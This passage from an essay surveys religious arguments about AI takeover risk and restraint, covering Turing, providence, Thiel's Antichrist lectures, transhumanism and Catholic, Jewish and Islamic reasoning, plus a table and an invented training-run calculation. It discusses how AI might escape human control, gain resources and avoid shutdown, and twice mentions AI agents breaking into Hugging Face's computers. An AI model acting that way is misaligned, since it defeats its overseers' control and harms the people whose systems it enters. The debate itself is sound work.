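Surveys show widespread unease about AI among American Christians, mostly over religious matters. Barna, a Christian research firm, surveyed 1,514 adults and 442 Protestant pastors online in late 2025. Christian Today's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* reports that 94 per cent of pastors, 83 per cent of practising Christians and 74 per cent of all adults were concerned that AI might misinterpret the Bible. Yet only 5 per cent of pastors wanted AI to refuse questions about disputed passages altogether.

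Most Protestant churchgoers in a survey covered by Baptist Press' *Lifeway, SBC leaders respond to research findings* (2026) said they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, while 28 per cent disagreed and 11 per cent were unsure. Lifeway, a Southern Baptist publisher, also surveyed 1,003 Protestant pastors in September 2025 and found that 42 per cent were using AI in ministry or experimenting with it. These figures do not show how many believers fear a takeover, or whether any of the joint statements changed their minds.

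People who are anxious about AI do not necessarily support restraining it. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told the Wall Street Journal that his congregation of about 150 was more anxious about AI than about wars or the economy. He preaches that AI "wants to be God" and links it to the end of the world in the Book of Revelation, but he agrees with Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead.

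## Which religious arguments count against the fear or against restraint?

Pastor Hutchinson fears AI, but other believers reject that fear on religious grounds, arguing that machines have no souls, that God will protect humanity, or that the fear of AI is a false religion. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, grants that AI is dangerous but argues that a worldwide effort to restrain it would be worse. A few religious groups welcome superintelligence as part of God's plan.

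### Machines have no souls

1. Thought and understanding require a soul, which only God can give.
2. God gives souls to human beings and not to machines.
3. Nothing that lacks understanding can rival human beings.
4. So machines cannot overtake human control.

Many religious writers accept the first two steps or something close to them. Fewer take the third. The Vatican and Pope Leo deny that AI understands anything, but neither concludes from this that it is safe. Osman Bakar's claim about prophetic intelligence comes close to the third step. Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor, a Baptist university in Texas, argues in *Non-Computable You* (2022) that no computer will ever be creative or understand anything, and he regards stories about machines ruling people as hype. He has also urged America to keep developing lethal autonomous weapons, so a mistake about the third step could do serious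 harm. Buddhists can't use the argument, because they deny that people have such souls.

The best-known answer is from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who was not religious. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) rejected every part of the theological objection to thinking machines but replied in theological terms. He thought the objection restricted God's power. God could surely give an elephant a soul if he wished, and would presumably improve its brain first so that it could serve the soul. The same could be true of a machine, and its builders would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children. Turing added that people had once quoted the Book of Joshua and the Psalms against Copernicus.

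Turing's reply shows only that God could give a machine a soul, and a believer can answer that there is no sign God ever will. Bringsjord (2010) argues in *God, souls, and Turing* that the theological objection is much stronger than Turing and his successors supposed. But Bringsjord and Turing disagree about whether a machine could think, and people could lose control of a machine without settling that question. Turing himself predicted in a 1951 talk that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

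The third step is the weak one. Deep Blue, a chess computer with no soul, beat the world champion in 1997. The virus that causes Covid-19 understands nothing, but in 2020 its spread led churches, mosques and synagogues all over the world to close. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026, whether or not they understood what they were doing. To take over, a machine would need to be good at getting into computers, acquiring money and persuading people, but it would not need to experience any of it.

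A defender can say that people are good at such things because they understand them, so a machine without understanding will fail as soon as it meets something new. The French philosopher René Descartes made this argument in 1637, claiming that a machine might utter words but, without a rational soul, could never arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it. Naftali Zvi Herz had already said the same of golems in his prayer book. Chatbots can now do this. A defender can always name another ability, such as scientific discovery, but the claim that machines will lack it is a prediction about engineering, and it would be rash to stake everyone's safety on it.

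The first two steps might be a reason for more fear. Many believers think conscience belongs to the soul. If so, a very capable machine without a soul would have no conscience to restrain it, and nobody could appeal to its mercy or shame. That supports the second premise of the secular case, that greater ability does not bring good aims.

### God will not let it happen

1. God governs history and intends humanity to survive until the end that he has chosen.
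2. Nothing that people make can defeat God's intention.
3. So machines will not end humanity, and nobody needs to restrain them.

Katir, the Hindu optimist, holds a version of this, with several gods instead of one. The evangelicals who signed the 2019 statement accept the second step but still want limits on AI. Some American politicians have applied the whole argument to climate change. At a congressional hearing in 2009, John Shimkus, a Republican from Illinois, read out God's promise to Noah after the Flood and concluded that man would not destroy the earth.

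In that promise (Genesis 8:21-22 and 9:11), God says that he will not strike down every living thing again and that there will be no second flood. The promise limits what he himself will do, but it doesn't commit him to stopping people from destroying every living thing. A few chapters earlier, he let Cain kill Abel.

Jews, Christians and Muslims also have teachings against counting on a rescue. In the Talmud, Rabbi Yannai warns people never to stand in a dangerous place and say that a miracle will save them, because the miracle may not come, and if it does, it will use up some of their merit (Shabbat 32a). In the Gospel of Matthew (4:5-7), the devil tells Jesus to jump from the top of the Temple, quoting a psalm in which angels protect the faithful. Jesus replies with a verse from Deuteronomy against putting God to the test. In a saying attributed to Muhammad, a man asks whether he should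 tie up his camel or leave it loose and trust in God, and Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust in God.

In the Bible, God often protects people through their own precautions. This counts against the argument, which a believer might make, that restraint is unnecessary even if recklessness is wrong. In Genesis 41, God warns Pharaoh in a dream that a famine is coming, and Joseph has Egypt store a fifth of its harvest for seven years. If Pharaoh had trusted in providence and stored nothing, he would have ignored the means that providence supplied. An engineer's warning about AI could be another such means.

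Past disasters also count against the argument. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people. The Lisbon earthquake struck on All Saints' Day in 1755 and buried worshippers in their churches. After the Holocaust, the American rabbi Richard Rubenstein stopped believing in a God who directs history, but Eliezer Berkovits, an Orthodox theologian, argued that God hides himself so that people can be free, even to do terrible things. Most believers kept their faith in providence through all these events, so they must think it is compatible with enormous suffering. An AI disaster that killed a third of humanity would be no less compatible with it.

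The remaining argument is the belief that humanity will not die out completely. Someone who is sure of this belief, which the secular view does not share, can reasonably worry less about extinction. But it does not rule out humans living under the control of machines. In the Book of Exodus, God's purpose survives even though the Israelites are slaves in Egypt for generations.

Churches that believe in providence have still taken extinction seriously. In a 1983 letter on nuclear weapons, the US Catholic bishops wrote that theirs was the first generation since Genesis with the power to virtually destroy God's creation, and they asked for arms control.

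### Fear of AI is a substitute religion

1. People who fear superintelligence expect an all-powerful being, the end of the world, and salvation if the right people prepare for it.
2. These are religious ideas in technical language.
3. People believe such things out of hope and dread and not because of evidence.
4. So nobody has good reason to share the fear.

Scholars of religion have documented the resemblance in the first two steps. Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) compares ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world with popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The ancient writers felt trapped in a world divided between good and evil, and they expected God to replace it with one where the faithful would live in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil feel trapped in bodies that age and forget, and they expect people to escape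 by moving their minds into machines. Geraci argues that these promises helped robotics researchers win prestige and public money. Most of the people he studied were hopeful about intelligent machines, so his evidence applies better to enthusiasts than to people who are afraid.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, has studied both hope and fear about AI. In one article she collected social media posts by people who felt "blessed by the algorithm", often as a joke, when a platform recommended their work or gave them a good day's business. In another she examined Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted on LessWrong in 2010, in which a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. A few readers were badly frightened, and Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post. Singler compares it with Pascal's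 wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

Neither Geraci nor Singler claims that a resemblance to religion makes a forecast false. The investor Marc Andreessen came close to claiming this in a 2023 essay, where he wrote that the movement worried about AI risk has the hallmarks of an apocalypse cult. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker also finds a promise of transcendence in Silicon Valley's visions of the future, but he argues separately that the visions are scientifically implausible. Becker's method is better because his scientific objections would hold even if the visions did not resemble religion.

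An example from astronomy shows how Andreessen's method can go wrong. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". Fred Hoyle, a leading British astronomer, disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. The theory did resemble Genesis, and critics could have attributed Lemaître's belief in it to his religion. But in 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation left over from the early universe, and most of them accepted that the universe had a beginning. Judging whether AI could escape human control likewise requires evidence about machines, such as their behaviour in July 2026.

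The third step is especially awkward for religious people, because an atheist could use it against any faith that has a god, a last judgement and a promise of salvation. A safer objection for believers is that some people treat AI as an idol, which is wrong whether or not the machine is dangerous. Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer and Orthodox convert, argues along these lines in *Against the Machine* (2025). He thinks that modern technology has taken the place of religion, and he concludes that people should refuse much of it, whereas Andreessen uses the same comparison with religion to dismiss restraint.

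The comparison is more useful for explaining how people talk about AI. In RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*, David Gibson, who directs a centre on religion and culture at Fordham University, says the end times may be the central impulse of American Christianity. He traces it from the religious revivals of the eighteenth century to the *Left Behind* novels. An audience that grew up with such stories knows how they go. A gradual handover to machines has no last day and so doesn't fit them, which may be one reason it gets less attention than a sudden takeover.

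It also points to a mistake that people who fear AI could make. The Millerites, followers of an American Baptist preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, some decided that the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of that group. Forecasters can guard against this mistake by saying beforehand what would change their minds. Bengio and colleagues did something similar in February 2026 when they judged that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control, a claim that later tests could prove wrong.

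### Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, a Protestant, co-founded PayPal, a payments company, and Palantir, which sells data analysis and surveillance software to governments. In autumn 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ whom many Christians expect to deceive the world before it ends. Someone leaked recordings of the lectures. He repeated the series in Rome in March 2026, a few blocks from the Vatican, and the Catholic universities first associated with it later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

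The fullest account of the first series is Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). Put together with his essays, the lectures contain roughly this argument:

1. The New Testament warns of a tyrant who will gain the whole world by promising "peace and safety" (1 Thessalonians 5:3).
2. Fear of catastrophe, including fear of AI, can persuade people to accept a world government.
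3. A world government strong enough to stop dangerous science would be a tyranny that nobody could escape.
4. This tyranny is more likely than the catastrophe, or at least people worry about it far too little.
5. So Christians should oppose global restraint and accept more risk from technology.

Thiel does not name the Antichrist, but he told his audience that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg are the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel considers such people naive rather than wicked. In his view, they help to build the treaties and moratoriums that a tyrant would later use.

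Thiel and Sam Wolfe, who works for his investment firm, develop the second step in *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things. After the atom bomb, they write, people asked "One world or none?", and many scientists chose one world. They find the same choice in Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, where a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions in New York and frightens America and the Soviet Union into uniting under one government. Thiel and Wolfe argue that a Christian should recognize this as a choice between the Antichrist and Armageddon, answer "Neither", and pray instead for new miracles and new technologies.

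*EA as Antichrist* adds an economic step to Thiel's case. The post appeared on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. It argues that if growth stops, people fight over what already exists, and that AI is the only likely source of growth in the near future, so slowing AI would bring its own dangers.

In Rome, Thiel put rough numbers on his fear. He estimated the chance of a third world war at well below 20 per cent, of a just peace at perhaps 20 per cent, and of an unjust peace, which sacrifices freedom for calm, at 60 per cent. These figures come from Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit theologian and Vatican official interviewed by Gressani (2026) in *Pourquoi l'Église de Léon XIV dit non*.

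Thiel has since turned against the pope. Common Dreams' *Pope Serving as 'Chinese Communist Agent' by Criticizing AI* reports that at a festival in Aspen in mid-2026 he called Leo an inadvertent "Chinese communist agent", because strict regulation could make America lose the AI race. Digi24's *Peter Thiel îi atacă dur pe Obama și pe Papa Leon* reports that, in new lectures in Nashville that autumn, he accused the pope of using AI to distract attention from sexual abuse in the Church. The remarks Digi24 quotes include no evidence for this accusation, which has no bearing on whether the pope is right about AI.

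### What theologians answer

Spadaro agrees with Thiel that "peace" can be a cover for injustice, and gives the example of the Yalta agreement of 1945, which brought stability to Europe but left half the continent subjugated. But he thinks Thiel misreads Paul's passage about peace and safety. In Spadaro's reading, Paul is warning people who have grown so comfortable that they no longer think they need saving. He is not warning them against peace, and he goes on to tell them to encourage one another and build each other up.

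Spadaro's second objection is that Thiel's logic allows no criticism to count against his view. If "peace" and "safety" are the Antichrist's slogans, anyone who asks for caution becomes a suspect. Spadaro compares this to asking a man whether he has stopped beating his wife. He also compares Thiel with the Millerites, who already had their date before they consulted the Bible. Thiel could reply that he is describing a tendency, not accusing everyone who wants a treaty. He would then need to explain how to tell a harmless treaty from a sinister one, and Reason's reporter notes that he refuses to give any systematic formula.

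In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the Canadian theologian Douglas Farrow rejects the choice between the Antichrist and Armageddon. He argues that in the Bible the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and meets his end there, so anyone who gets one gets the other. The katechon is a mysterious restrainer in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians who holds the Antichrist back for a time. Farrow reads Thiel as casting the free technology entrepreneur in this role. He objects that the lust for power is what needs restraint, and that nobody has reason to trust the prudence of technology billionaires, who do not trust each other's.

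The katechon has a poor record as a guide to politics. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist whose ideas influenced Thiel, saw it in a line of powers from the Roman Empire to the Third Reich, according to Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*. Thiel told his San Francisco audience that America was the natural candidate for both the katechon and the Antichrist. If the same country can be either, the prophecy is no help in deciding whether to strengthen it.

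Other critics question Thiel's standing as a Christian thinker. Paolo Benanti called his view a heresy, according to Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026), and Gibson thinks Thiel misreads Pope Benedict XVI, on whom he relies heavily. In Evangelicals Now's *The Antichrist?* (2026), Leonardo de Chirico, a Protestant, accuses Thiel of mixing ideas about the end of the world with a politics in which the rich rule.

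Lichtenberg and Spadaro both note that the theory suits Thiel's business, since regulators would constrain Palantir and the AI companies near it. That is a reason to check his claims carefully, as it is with the Future of Life Institute's grants, but the third step of his argument deserves an answer whoever benefits from it. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom, one of Thiel's "legionnaires", considered whether some inventions might be so dangerous that only worldwide surveillance and policing could prevent disaster. Bostrom also counts a permanent global tyranny among the ways humanity could lose its future. Thiel has identified a real danger of restraint, which people can recognize without believing in the Antichrist.

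But restraint does not require a world government. Almost every country has joined the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have visited nuclear sites for decades without governing any country. Thiel might not find this reassuring, because he counts tax treaties and financial surveillance as parts of an "Antichrist-like system". The international body proposed in the Indian essay on the Brahmastra, which is modeled on the rules against money laundering, would presumably alarm him too. Counting such things makes his warning much weaker, though, because tax treaties have been around for about a century and people who live under them can still vote out the governments that sign them.

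His numbers don't support the fourth step either, because an unjust peace, unlike an inescapable tyranny, can end. The one that began at Yalta lasted about 45 years, until the people of eastern Europe ended it. A takeover by machines might never end, so even a small chance of it could outweigh a large chance of another unjust peace.

Unrestrained development might also produce the ruler Thiel fears. A superintelligence that obeyed one company or one state would be a better instrument of world government than any treaty. According to Reason, the columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use Palantir's own technology. Thiel's favourite source, Vladimir Solovyov's *A Short Story of the Antichrist* (1900), also links the Antichrist to technology. In it, a charming humanitarian becomes emperor of the world and promises universal peace, much as Thiel describes, but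 his chief helper is a wonder-worker who has mastered the latest Western science and can bring fire down from the sky. An old monk finally exposes the emperor by asking what he believes about Christ. That test concerns worship and would not help a reader decide whether to limit training runs.

### Superintelligence as God's plan

Religious transhumanists believe that God wants people to overcome their biological limits through technology. Many of them draw on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. He thought that evolution was drawing all minds together towards a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. The Vatican warned Catholics in 1962 that his works contained serious errors. One of his followers, the Franciscan theologian Ilia Delio, treats AI in *Re-Enchanting the Earth* (2020) as a possible next stage in this evolution, provided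 that religion gives it a direction.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association began in Utah in 2006 and has no official standing in the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, but it starts from the church's teaching that people can become like God. In part of his New God Argument, Lincoln Cannon, one of the association's founders, argues that beings with superhuman abilities could easily destroy each other, so any that survive for long are probably more compassionate than we are. He concludes that if humanity has a superhuman future, it will probably be a kind one.

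Even if Cannon is right about the survivors, he gives no reason to think humanity will be among them. He recognises this and treats humanity's survival as a matter of trust. His reasoning also works less well for machines than for rival superhumans. A cruel superhuman living among many others may provoke a war that destroys it, but a single AI that had wiped out its makers would have nobody left to fight.

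The Christian Transhumanist Association makes a more modest claim, that God's mission includes the renewal of humanity and that Christians should take part in it by working against illness, hunger and death. A member could support medical AI on these grounds and still endorse the red line that Jewish and Christian leaders drew in Rome, because faith in a final transformation does not determine which company should bring it about or how soon.

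Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, went further and founded a church, Way of the Future, to promote the worship of a godhead based on AI. In 2017 he told *Wired* that a machine far smarter than people would in effect be a god, and that he wanted control of the planet to pass to it peacefully. He hoped it would treat humanity as a beloved elder, or perhaps as a pet. He closed the church a few years later and announced its revival in 2023.

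Most religious critics of AI would call this idolatry. It also depends on a gamble unrelated to theology, because Levandowski expected the machine to be grateful to those who had helped it. This resembles the basilisk argument, with gratitude for helping in place of punishment for not helping. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence would reward its helpers.

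## How do religious arguments compare with the secular case?

Few religious writers on AI go through the five premises of the secular case, but many take a position on one or two of them while discussing something else.

| Premise | Accept | Reject | Leave open or pass over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI may exceed human ability | Benanti, Doko, Laukkonen and colleagues; Pope Leo for particular abilities | Cherlow, Bakar, Marks | Grossman, the Islamic Fiqh Academy |
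| 2. Ability does not bring good aims | Koppel, Kitanovich, Laukkonen and colleagues | Gersonides for minds without bodies; Doctor and colleagues in part; the Vatican in 2025 in part, since it held that AI pursues human goals | Grossman |
| 3. Most aims favour gaining resources and avoiding shutdown | Laukkonen and colleagues, the Brahmastra essay | AbuTaleb and colleagues, who treat AI as a tool without a will | The Vatican in 2025, Pope Leo |
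| 4. Competition discourages caution | Pope Leo, Hongladarom | Rosen in part, since he trusts voluntary standards | The Islamic Fiqh Academy |
| 5. Testing may miss the fault | Laukkonen and colleagues; Pope Leo in part, since he says developers do not fully understand their systems | AbuTaleb and colleagues in part, since they trust guardrails and human approval | The Islamic Fiqh Academy |

Religious teachers have long dealt with greed and rivalry, so they can easily accept premise 4. Hardly any of them discuss premise 3, which separates a takeover from an ordinary accident. A system with bad aims but no reason to gain power might ruin a hospital's records, but people could then switch it off. Laukkonen and colleagues do accept premise 3, but they start from the work of AI safety researchers, so their agreement is not independent support for it.

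Christians have their own reason to accept premise 2. Joshua Treviño, an Orthodox writer, notes in *What the Vatican gets right, and wrong, about AI* (Engelsberg Ideas) that Christianity has always recognised nonhuman intelligences, the angels and the demons, and he finds it striking that the encyclical leaves them out. Thomas Aquinas taught that the fallen angels kept their natural intelligence when they turned to evil. If so, a mind far above the human level can have terrible aims, as Bostrom claims of machines. Treviño brings up angels and demons for a different reason. He expects an AI to claim consciousness one day, and he thinks people who base rights on ability will have no answer to it.

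Like Häggström, the AI risk blogger Zvi Mowshowitz links Leo's silence on existential risk to the pope's view of machine minds. In *RTMH* he quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who wants the Church to consider what people should do once they are no longer the most intelligent beings on the planet. Ball does not want the pope to grant AI a soul or feelings, and the Church could answer his question without changing what it teaches about souls.

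Another explanation for Leo's silence, offered by a reader of the LessWrong copy of *RTMH*, is that the end of humanity has to fit the Second Coming of Christ. In this reader's view, a nuclear war might fit but a machine takeover does not. There is no evidence that Leo reasoned this way, and a takeover that left people alive would not conflict with the Second Coming anyway.

### What would be lost?

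Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, makes the most careful comparison of Christian and secular reasoning about extinction. He begins with a secular calculation of the kind effective altruists often make. If humanity survives another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living 100 years, there will be 100 million billion future lives. Raising the chance of that future by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth about a billion lives. In a 2018 survey that Riedener cites, leaders of the effective altruism movement rated work on the far future 33 times as effective as work against poverty.

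In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that such calculations exaggerate. One mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything else. Riedener cites an informal poll in which risk experts put the chance of extinction this century at 19 per cent. If every century were that dangerous, humanity could expect only about four more, with roughly 43 billion lives. Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth about 430 lives instead of a billion.

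Another mistake, according to Thorstad, is to consider the total risk over the whole future instead of the risk in each period. To have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. A tiny improvement in the total can therefore require an enormous improvement in every century. Thorstad also objects that people neglect how populations change, since the population may not stay at 10 billion.

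Riedener's own argument does not depend on how many people would have lived. Following Aquinas, he gives three reasons why it would be gravely wrong for humanity to destroy itself:

- **Natural law:** Humanity has a duty to continue the species. Individuals may stay celibate, but if everyone died, humanity would fail in all its purposes at once and could never try again.
- **Humility:** Decisions about life and death belong to God, and people would have made one on an astronomical scale.
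- **The value of humanity:** Of all bodily creatures, only human beings can know God, so creation would lose the most valuable thing in it.

He illustrates the last reason with a lizard basking in the sun. For a standard utilitarian, a world containing only this lizard and its slight pleasure differs in degree from a world full of flourishing people, whereas for Aquinas it differs in kind.

These reasons still hold after Thorstad's corrections, but Riedener applies them only to cases where people die out before any other intelligence replaces them. He leaves open whether the universe might become more valuable if "a more perfect form of reason" took over. That is a serious gap for anyone who fears AI, because machines might outlast people. Aquinas finds the image of God in the human intellect, so his followers would have to explain why an intelligent machine does not have it too. The Vatican's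 claim that AI does not really understand anything offers an answer. If it is true, a universe run by machines would have nobody in it who could know God or anything else.

Religious writers also fear losses that could occur even if everyone survives. Secular writers can count some of these as existential risks. But if a benevolent machine kept everyone healthy and entertained, many religious writers would call the outcome a disaster, while someone judging by welfare alone might consider it good.

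It is less clear what religious thinkers could say people had lost if machines ruled them. The Vatican teaches that human dignity "remains intact in all circumstances" (par. 34), so no machine could remove it. Treviño mentions that the Church also speaks of dignity in social, moral and existential senses. People ruled by machines could keep their worth as human beings but lose the conditions they need to live and act in keeping with it.

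Responsibility is a clearer case. The Vatican quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it unworthy of people to transfer responsibility to a machine (par. 111). In *The Pope's love letter to humanity at the dawn of AI*, published in The Immanent Frame, law professor Anna Su explains why people might not get that responsibility back. Aquinas held that people form virtues by acting on them repeatedly, and Su infers that people lose virtues they stop practising. If machines make the decisions, people have fewer occasions to exercise prudence, patience or courage.

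Su also recalls Isaiah's satire on a man who burns half a piece of wood to cook his dinner, carves the other half into a god, and doesn't see the absurdity (Isaiah 44). People who worshipped a machine they had built would make the same mistake. Welfare calculations have no obvious place for the loss involved in such worship, and an atheist would not consider it a loss.

Arizona State University's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) compares an international AI safety report, which it describes as addressing external threats, with the Vatican's 2025 note, which it describes as addressing internal crises. It argues that each kind of problem worsens the other. For example, if nobody controls AI disinformation, people lose trust in a shared reality. Internal crises could also worsen external threats, since people who had stopped checking what machines told them would be slow to notice a takeover.

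### Where does the danger start?

In the secular case, the danger starts when training gives a system aims that its makers did not intend. Most religious writers start with the makers themselves. Aquinas considers pride, the desire for a place above the one God has assigned, the worst sin. Riedener observes that in most stories of self-inflicted extinction, people fall victim to technologies they could not control, so they must have overestimated their mastery. Pride in this sense includes the failure to control a system's aims, because a builder who wrongly believes his tests are good enough is overestimating his mastery.

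Aquinas also describes people who fall short through sloth, a sorrow that keeps them from doing good. Riedener does not apply this idea to AI, but sloth fits a gradual handover better than pride does, because an official can let a program decide just to avoid the tedium of checking it, without trying to be like God.

Leo traces the danger to the love of power and profit. Mowshowitz could not see how Leo's use of the Tower of Babel supported this, since in Genesis God stops the builders because together they could do anything. His readers suggested Leo was following Augustine, whose *City of God* contrasts a community built on the love of God with one built on the love of self. Mowshowitz accepted this but still thinks Leo missed a better parallel in the golden calf, because people in the AI industry may be idolising superintelligence itself as well as money.

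The two explanations suggest different remedies. Giving the work to a public laboratory with no shareholders would remove the profit motive, but the laboratory would train its systems by methods similar to those behind the boat-racing program, which went wrong without anyone being greedy. If a technical solution corrected the machines' bad aims, proud or greedy owners would still have machines that obeyed them perfectly. Most plausible disasters need both a fault in the system and a builder in too much of a hurry to find it.

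### Whose values should a machine serve?

Researchers on alignment mostly ask how to make a machine reliably follow any values. In paragraph 107, Leo objects that a few people would then choose the values for everyone else. Mowshowitz reads the paragraph as a call for consultations that would hold up useful technology and help no one. He also says that Leo does not propose a sensible democratic process for choosing the values.

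Other secular writers are closer to the pope. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call for more diversity in the academic study of existential risk and for democratic decisions about the field's policy recommendations. Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that AI companies are the next tier of risk. Religious and secular thinkers can therefore agree that a few executives should not decide a machine's morals.

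Agreeing on the morals is much harder. Leo calls abortion and euthanasia gravely wrong, but many democracies permit one or both. When a patient in Canada, where assisted death is legal, asks a medical AI about it, the AI can explain the procedure, refuse, or send the patient to a doctor, and each choice favours somebody's morality. Christians also disagree among themselves. Riedener notes that many now reject what Aquinas taught about contraception, suicide and the death penalty.

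Open discussion might at least produce a fair procedure, such as deferring to each country's law. The companies cannot postpone the question until they solve the technical problem, because they already train values into their models.

### What should people do?

Secular proposals mostly consist of tests, pauses and treaties, and they usually let a system's makers use it once it passes good enough tests. Many religious writers would forbid people to delegate certain decisions even to a machine that never made a mistake. Pope Leo's ban on delegating lethal decisions in war also covers "otherwise irreversible" ones, a phrase that could apply to many other decisions, such as letting an AI system train its own successor.

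Mowshowitz thinks such limits can hurt the people they are meant to protect. He gives the example of American colleges that dropped the SAT, a standardised admissions test, partly in the name of equality. He argues that poorer students do better under the test than when officials judge the whole person. He also objects to Leo's demand that people be able to examine and challenge every decision an AI makes. Nobody can fully explain how a human mind reaches a decision either, so he thinks the demand amounts to a ban.

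Leo could reply that a human judge can at least be questioned, overruled and punished. That is a good reply in court, where somebody has to answer to the person who loses, but it is weaker in medicine. If a machine diagnosed cancer more accurately than doctors, more patients would die if we insisted on a doctor's judgement.

Testing systems and limiting delegation also fail in different circumstances. People will hand over more and more to a system that passes every test, so testing alone could speed up a gradual handover. A ban on delegation applies only to people, so it would not stop a machine that has escaped their control. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face without anyone delegating the attack to them. A strict limit would still help to prevent a takeover if it kept systems away from money, weapons and other computers from the start.

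Besides such limits, Leo asks for a slower pace, rigorous evaluation and an international framework to curb the technological arms race. But he doesn't say who should evaluate a model or what result should stop its release. One reader of Transformer's article on the encyclical asked whether the head of an AI company would rather receive a lecture about data and water or a rule that no leading model may be released without independent evaluation.

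Riedener also finds a difference in what people may do to prevent a disaster. A strict utilitarian might have to kill an innocent scientist if that lowered the risk enough. For Aquinas, some acts are wrong whatever their results, so a Christian may not kill, lie or steal even to save humanity. Many secular people accept similar limits. The difference would matter if someone proposed to sabotage a laboratory, but not for research or treaties, which stay within those limits.

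### One training run, judged in four ways

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company plans a training run with a 2 per cent chance of irreversible loss of control. If all goes well, the new system will lead to medicines that save 50 million lives. If the company waits five years for better safeguards, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent, but 10 million of those people die before the medicines arrive.

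An expected-value calculation multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. If every loss of control killed all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, running now would save 49 million lives on average (98 per cent of 50 million) and lose 160 million (2 per cent of 8 billion), a net loss of 111 million. The result becomes a net gain if only one loss of control in four is fatal, and a net loss again if the calculation includes the 43 billion future lives from the earlier example.

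| Assumption | Run now | Wait five years | Never run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every loss of control kills everyone; only living people count | −111 million | about 0 | 0 |
| One in four kills everyone; only living people count | +9 million | +30 million | 0 |
| One in four kills everyone; future people count too | −204 million | −23 million | 0 |

Under the second assumption the company should wait, though running now would still be better than never running. Under the third it should never run. Someone has to choose between these assumptions, because the choice can't be made by arithmetic. Someone also has to supply the 2 per cent, which nobody knows how to measure. If humans lost control but everyone survived, the calculation would count only the missing medicines as a loss. To include the loss of freedom, a person who values it would have to say how many lives it is worth.

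The Jewish rule on doubtful danger to life applies even to a 2 per cent danger from the machine, but it also applies to the danger to the patients. Under the precedents, the decision then depends on whether a danger is at hand. The patients are ill now, but their medicine does not exist. The machine poses no danger until the company starts the run, but then it threatens everybody.

A rabbi could compare the training run to a roof without a parapet and tell the company to wait, or compare it to a sea voyage and allow the run. He has to choose the comparison himself, because neither rule determines which one applies.

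**Catholic prudence.** Riedener relies on the doctrine of double effect, under which people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but do not intend. As Riedener reads Aquinas, this depends on how good the intended result is, how bad the side effect is, and whether the harmful act is necessary. Good intentions are not enough, so a driver may not speed over a pedestrian crossing to get to a meeting on time. Aquinas counts someone who kills by accident, without due care, as guilty of a kind of homicide.

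Running now looks unnecessary, because the company could wait and still save 40 million people at a quarter of the risk. Riedener believes safer options usually mean giving up little. In this example, though, waiting would save 10 million fewer people, and Aquinas gives no figure for how much benefit people must give up for safety. In Riedener's view, the company also couldn't make up for carelessness by donating to hospitals, because avoiding reckless harm is a strict duty that charity can't offset.

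Aquinas is even less help with the 2 per cent risk. He says in one passage that consequences which follow only accidentally and seldom do not make an act better or worse. Taken literally, this would let the company ignore the danger. Riedener argues that this cannot be right, because throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they hit a passer-by only 5 per cent of the time. He proposes reading the doctrine in terms of expected value or something like it. This is sensible, but it again raises the question of which numbers to use.

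**The Islamic priority of averting harm.** A jurist who followed AbuTaleb and colleagues would probably stop the run, but he would first have to judge a 2 per cent risk significant. On al-Shatibi's scale that risk might count as rare, which would permit the run. The scale has no rule for how far a graver harm lowers the threshold.

A jurist who preferred Izz al-Din's rule would weigh the harm against the benefit, which would require much the same estimates as the secular calculation. Ranking definite harms above speculative benefits would not settle the case, because the medicines and the loss of control are both uncertain, while the patients' illness is definite.

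These arguments extend old rules to a case that no rabbi, pope or mufti cited here has decided. Waiting does fairly well under all four methods, mainly because the example assumes that waiting improves safety. If five more years did not improve safety, both the jurists and the economists would have to choose between the patients and everyone else.

### How would control fail, and what is it for?

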